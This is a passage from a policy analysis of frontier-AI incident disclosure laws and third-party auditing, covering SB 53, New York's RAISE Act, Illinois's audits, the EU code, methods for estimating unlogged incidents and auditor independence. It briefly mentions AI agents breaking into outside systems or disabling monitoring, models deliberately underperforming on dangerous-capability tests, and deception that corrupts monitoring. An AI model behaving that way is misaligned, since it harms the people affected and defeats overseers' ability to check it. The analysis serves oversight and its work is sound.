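New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models, and developers can use its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's strictest chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk.

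| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
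| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | Frameworks and model reports | Frameworks | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |

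Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is broadly similar to the New York and California laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, a requirement that California dropped. The audits start in 2028 and are the first that any state has required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but a shorter deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. The EU code is more useful here because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives developers five days to report them. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that description even if no one is killed or injured. It is less clear whether the code would have applied to the models involved, since they were experimental and the AI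 Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market.

The EU's penalties also rise with a company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, equal to the maximum penalty for 600 violations of SB 53. But the fine is for breaking the AI Act, not the code, and a developer that hasn't signed the code can try to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

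## Which findings carry over to frontier AI, and the rules they support

The platform audits and the AI disputes differ in what companies disclosed, who could check it and what happened when it fell short.

| Case | What the company disclosed | Who could check it | Main failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's political ads, 2020–21 | Ads with a political label | Researchers who saved running ads | Facebook caught about 22% of undeclared political ads | Bad publicity |
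| Meta's scam ads in Japan, 2024 | All running ads | Officials, by keyword search | Staff deleted the scams officials were likely to find | None in Japan |
| X's ad archive in the EU | All ads | Researchers and the European Commission | Missing ads and very slow searches | €35 million fine, under appeal |
| Meta's ad records in Washington State | Records of political ads, on request | Anyone who asked | Unlawful responses to 12 requests | $35 million judgment, which Meta is contesting |
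| Facebook's complaint figures in Germany, 2018 | Totals | A federal office | Facebook counted only complaints made through one form | €2 million fine |
| White House AI promises, 2023 | Whatever each company chose | Researchers reading public documents | Very little evidence on the security of model weights | None |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | A model card | Anyone who noticed the release | The card appeared 22 days after the model | Public criticism |
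| OpenAI's agent incidents, 2026 | 27 incidents | Victims, and California by subpoena | OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 | Lawsuit pending |

Outsiders usually exposed the failure by comparing the disclosure with other evidence, such as ads they had saved, competitors' figures or a product already on sale. The clean-up in Japan became known only through leaked documents. Every fine in the table was imposed under a law, while companies whose promises were voluntary faced criticism at most.

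### Where the comparison with ads holds and where it fails

Ads are numerous, similar to one another and visible to users, whereas a developer releases only a handful of models a year, and two events in its incident log may have little in common. For example, one agent might have opened a folder it shouldn't have, while another broke into another company's systems. Users can't see most of these events. Publishing the details is also riskier, because an ad archive contains what people have already seen, while a full account of how testers got a model to explain a pathogen could help someone do harm.

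The platform auditors' best method therefore doesn't work for much of what matters in AI. Mozilla could test an archive by saving 100 ads and looking for them in it, but outsiders have no access to a developer's internal test runs, so they can't check whether its incident reports leave any out. The method still works for facts that outsiders can observe, such as a model on sale without a system card or a break-in that the victim noticed. To check anything else, an outsider needs the developer's own records or an employee willing to talk.

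Facebook was weak at detecting undeclared political ads, and the same weakness would matter more for an AI developer. Facebook's archive still held about 97% of the known political ads because most advertisers declared their own. Nobody declares in advance that an agent will misbehave, so a developer's log contains only the incidents that its monitoring detects or that staff or victims notice. Developers can record everything their agents do on the company's own computers, which is an advantage over Facebook, which often could not tell who was behind an ad, but the records help only if someone examines them.

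The lesson from Japan also applies more strongly to frontier AI, because Meta's staff had to guess which words officials would search for, whereas a developer that has seen an evaluator's questions can train its model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for developers to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluators' questions without consent. It also suggests that evaluators plant distinctive "canary" data among the questions, which could later reveal whether a model had been trained on them. Unlike an ad, which stays the same whoever looks at it, a model may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

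Disputes over definitions also matter more among a dozen models than among a million ads, because a single wrong label can remove the most important safety report of the year. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and the Hugging Face attack reportedly fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

Error rates are less useful for AI disclosure than for ads. Le Pochat's team could estimate Facebook's precision from 300 detected ads because one mislabelled ad matters about as much as another. But a developer that disclosed 79 minor incidents and hid a catastrophic one would have disclosed almost 99% of its incidents. Statistics still help with what a developer has in large numbers, such as agent sessions and alerts from monitoring software, but someone must examine the most serious incidents individually.

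The idea of publishing everything only partly carries over to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and SB 53 allows redactions. But usually only the details of an event need to be secret, not its existence. A developer could publish the date, the model involved and whether anyone outside was affected without explaining how to repeat the attack. An outsider can also check the redactions, as METR did when it read one developer's unredacted safety document and then commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

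### Six rules, and which of them need a law

| Rule | What a company can promise by itself | What a law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Define triggers by observable facts | Plain definitions of "release" and "incident" | The same definitions for every developer |
| Keep a register of all models and serious events | The register | A duty to keep it complete and show it to inspectors |
| Date every version and keep the old ones | The whole rule | A penalty for stopping |
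| Allow unannounced sampling | An invitation, which it can withdraw | A right to inspect |
| Protect people who check | A promise not to sue testers or close their accounts | A right of access, and protection for employees |
| Make silence cost more than it gains | Very little | Penalties that grow with the stakes |

A good trigger is a fact that two people with different interests would report the same way. "An agent used a computer system outside the company without permission" meets that standard, but SB 53's phrase "materially increased" catastrophic risk does not. For releases, the British parliamentarians' definition works well because anybody can check whether the public can use a model.

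Computing power is a poor trigger for deciding which models a law covers, because outsiders can't observe it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, noted that public estimates put only three models above California's computing threshold as of May 2026. Developers rarely publish the true figure, so the public can't tell from those estimates which models the law covers. Revenue is easier to verify, so a law could instead cover every new general-purpose model from a company above a revenue threshold.

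Companies can apply the same principle to their own safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing optional clauses with "if–then" commitments. Anthropic's framework, for example, said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before deciding whether a model's safeguards were adequate. An if–then version would name the test result after which the company must seek that input.

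Observable triggers will catch many trivial events, which is tolerable if most of them go into a register and not to a regulator. The register would list every model, including those that only staff use, and every event that meets a trigger. Each entry would record when the company noticed the event, what happened, whether the company judged it reportable and why. The entries for events judged not reportable are the most useful, because an inspector can test the company's judgement only if she can see what it chose not to report. Reasons written at the time would also help a court decide whether a company had invented its reading of an unclear rule afterwards.

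Companies have a legal reason to avoid writing such things down. Homewood and colleagues point out that evidence that a company knew of a harm and did not respond adequately can help establish negligence. A voluntary register is therefore likely to have the fewest entries on the events that matter most. A law can reduce this problem by treating a promptly recorded event much more leniently than a concealed one. In the United States, a register of past events should also survive a free speech challenge more easily than a duty to publish forecasts, judging by the rulings on California's climate laws.

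Companies could start keeping dated versions at once, with little effort. A developer would leave every old safety framework and system card online, with the date and a list of changes. Outsiders can check this by saving their own copies. For a confidential register, the company could regularly publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later received the file could recompute the code and would get a different result if someone had altered an entry. This check would not detect entries that were already false when the company published the hash.

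Protected access has to cover employees as well as outside testers. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed would help a researcher who probes a public chatbot, but it would not reveal events inside the company that employees may be the only people to know about. SB 53 protects only staff who manage the most serious risks. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act altogether.

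Penalties have to take account of how often concealment succeeds. For a company that considers only money:

- Expected cost of silence = chance of discovery × penalty

Suppose hiding an incident saves a developer $20 million by keeping a launch on schedule, and one hidden incident in ten comes to light. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make disclosure cheaper. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, concealment would pay whenever it saved more than $100,000. Better inspections could reduce the penalty needed. If they raised the chance of discovery to one in two, just over $40 million would be enough for the $20 million incident.

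Real companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and their own staff, so many would disclose even when silence would cost less. But Meta made this kind of cost comparison over its scam ads, and it obeyed Taiwan's verification rule once the threatened fines exceeded its local profit.

### How many incidents are missing from a log?

An auditor can estimate the total number of incidents from two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose a developer's log contains 40 incidents. Victims, journalists and researchers have separately found 15, and six of those are also in the log.

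- Share of the outsiders' incidents that the developer logged = 6 ÷ 15 = 40%
- Estimated total = 40 × 15 ÷ 6 = 100

The developer logged 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it logged the same share of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 49 different incidents, so about 51 would be on neither list.

This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the developer was just as likely to log an incident that outsiders found as one they missed. But a break-in at another company often reaches both lists because the victim complains, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If complaints had raised the overlap from six to 12, the formula would give a total of 50, and the log would look 80% complete. The formula would give too high a total for a developer that watches its test environments closely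 but ignores what its agents do on the internet, because its log would share few entries with the outsiders' list.

An auditor can reduce the first problem by excluding incidents that the developer learned about only from outsiders. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack would not count as one OpenAI found. The result would measure how much the developer's own monitoring catches, which is the more useful figure. Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident, which is another reason to use observable triggers.

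Even with independent lists, the estimate is imprecise when the numbers are small. If six of 15 incidents appear in the log, the 95% confidence interval for the log's completeness runs from about 16% to 68%, so the total number of incidents could be anywhere from 60 to 245. A regulator shouldn't fine a company based on such an estimate, but it would have good reason to inspect one whose log appeared to be 40% complete.

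### Did the company sort its incidents correctly?

A second calculation tests the events that a developer recorded but decided not to report. Suppose an inspector arrives without notice and draws 60 of these events at random from the register. She reads the full record of each and finds none that the developer should have reported. If 5% of the unreported events had been reportable, she would have been unlikely to miss them all:

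- Chance of drawing none = 0.95^60 = 4.6%

She can therefore say with about 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the unreported events were reportable. A handy approximation, when a sample contains no failures, is to divide three by the sample size:

- 95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 60 = 5%

If the register lists 2,000 unreported events, 5% would still be 100 wrongly withheld reports. She would need a clean sample of about 300 to lower the bound to 1%.

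The draw must be random, and the company must not know it in advance. If the developer chose the 60 events, or had time to rewrite the records, the result would be little better as evidence than the Japanese officials' searches. But random sampling tends to miss rare disasters. If one of the 2,000 events was catastrophic, a sample of 60 would have only a 3% chance of including it. The inspector should therefore read every entry with obvious warning signs, such as an agent disabling monitoring or reaching another company's systems, and sample the rest.

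An auditor who samples events from a developer's register can't draw one that was never entered, so a clean sample is no evidence that the register is complete. To check completeness, she needs to compare the register with a second list of events or get direct access to the logs the developer used to compile the register.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

California and New York ask developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors, but do not require them to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without compulsory outside verification, California might enforce its law only in egregious cases. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, but concludes that California must strengthen its capacity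 to assess developers and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Illinois goes further by requiring each large frontier developer, from January 1, 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must describe how far the developer complied and make recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI.

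The developer hires its own auditor, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act, and also writes the framework that the auditor checks. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. If a developer promises in its framework to "consider" outside testing before each release, an auditor could find a record of managers briefly considering it and correctly report that the company had complied.

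Annual audits can also go out of date quickly. An auditor might spend the spring examining a model that the developer replaces in June. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor changes in between.

The penalties are modest. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A thorough audit might cost about as much as the first fine, so a developer that cared only about money would have little reason to commission one in 2028, although repeated fines would soon change that.

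### How much an auditor would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What can still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks of tests, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
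| 2. Moderate | Mostly direct evidence gathered over months | Problems in areas not sampled, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Continuous access to all relevant activities | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

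They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At level 2, an auditor could catch a company that published only its favourable test results, but would still assume that the areas sampled were representative and that the company was not actively deceiving anyone. Meta's clean-up in Japan would have made the first assumption false, and arguably the second.

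In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, partly because nobody had the technology to account for all of a company's computing. Drawing 60 entries from a register doesn't require that technology. A law could add unannounced sampling to a level 2 audit without waiting for the rest of level 4.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason for some caution about the cost estimates and the recommended levels. It is less of a concern for the list of what each level would miss, because auditors would not benefit from exaggerating those gaps.

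Giving auditors deeper access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across all the companies studied, but the theft of one frontier model's weights could do exceptional damage. Banks and defence companies already manage such risks by letting auditors read documents only on site, recording which files they open and limiting each person to one part of the business. Most questions about disclosure don't require access to the weights. For example, to check whether a company left an incident out of its report, an inspector needs the incident records and the relevant logs.

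Similar precautions protect trade secrets. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a redacted version or a summary. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of options for voluntary reviews. Under the most minimal option, a company would only announce that a review had taken place, and the public would learn almost nothing. Under the most thorough, it would publish a summary and delay some releases until it complied in key areas.

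Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would improve on the first DSA audits, in which auditors gave no opinion on many of the duties that regulators were already investigating.

### Who should choose and pay the auditors

Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example of how auditors hired by the companies they audit can slip into "rubber stamping". AI assessors depend on developers for access as well as money, and could lose early access to the next model if they write a critical report.

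The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each, so it would need a good deal of other work to meet the usual limit.

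Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI. Because large accounting firms have little experience of frontier AI and specialist evaluators have little experience of auditing, Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

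Experts also move between the two sides. Of the Carnegie report's 13 writers and five advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Waiting periods between such jobs would protect independence but further shrink the pool of experts. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees contribute technical expertise to an audit but not lead it.

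It would be better if developers did not choose the auditors they pay. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator could assign each of them an accredited auditor. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funds, industry levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. Brundage and colleagues would, however, require the money to come from someone other than the audited company at level 3 and above.

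A levy would also address much of the objection that audits favour large companies. Some audit costs are the same for every company, so a flat requirement takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Illinois deals with this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. With a levy of 0.1% of revenue, a company just above that threshold would pay about $500,000, roughly the price of a level 1 audit. A company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million, which could help fund closer scrutiny of the most advanced models.

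Governments could also conduct the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But it also describes the weakness of a proposed US federal scheme in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so its review would become a formality if it were understaffed. Government assessors may also face political pressure, so it seems safer to let public inspectors and accredited private auditors check each other's work than to rely on either alone.

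### Amodei's plan and the Paris Call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators". He described these evaluators in an earlier essay as outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

Neither of the calculations can reveal an incident that never entered the register, but embedded evaluators might hear about it by reading internal messages and attending meetings. However, daily contact can weaken their independence, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop doing so. A law would need to specify who appoints, dismisses and pays them, and whether they can report to a regulator without the company's approval. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June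 2026, would have each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. A published review would be better than a private report, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier version of the plan because Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The objection is strongest where a proposal leaves decisions to developers. If a regulator chose the auditors and set the definitions, suggesting the audits would give Anthropic little control, though it might still be able to afford them more easily than its smaller competitors could.

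Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that the White House might resist.

The Paris Call, a declaration signed on November 9, 2026, is much less specific. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that allows no outside evaluation could argue that it is keeping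 this promise. The declaration doesn't specify who would choose the evaluators, pay them or decide what they see. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

Some of its other promises would be useful if the signatories made them precise. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make missing reports easier to notice. They also recognised the value of sharing information about early warning signs of serious incidents as well as actual harm. SB 53 mostly leaves out such warning signs. But the signatories set no deadline for sharing them, and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
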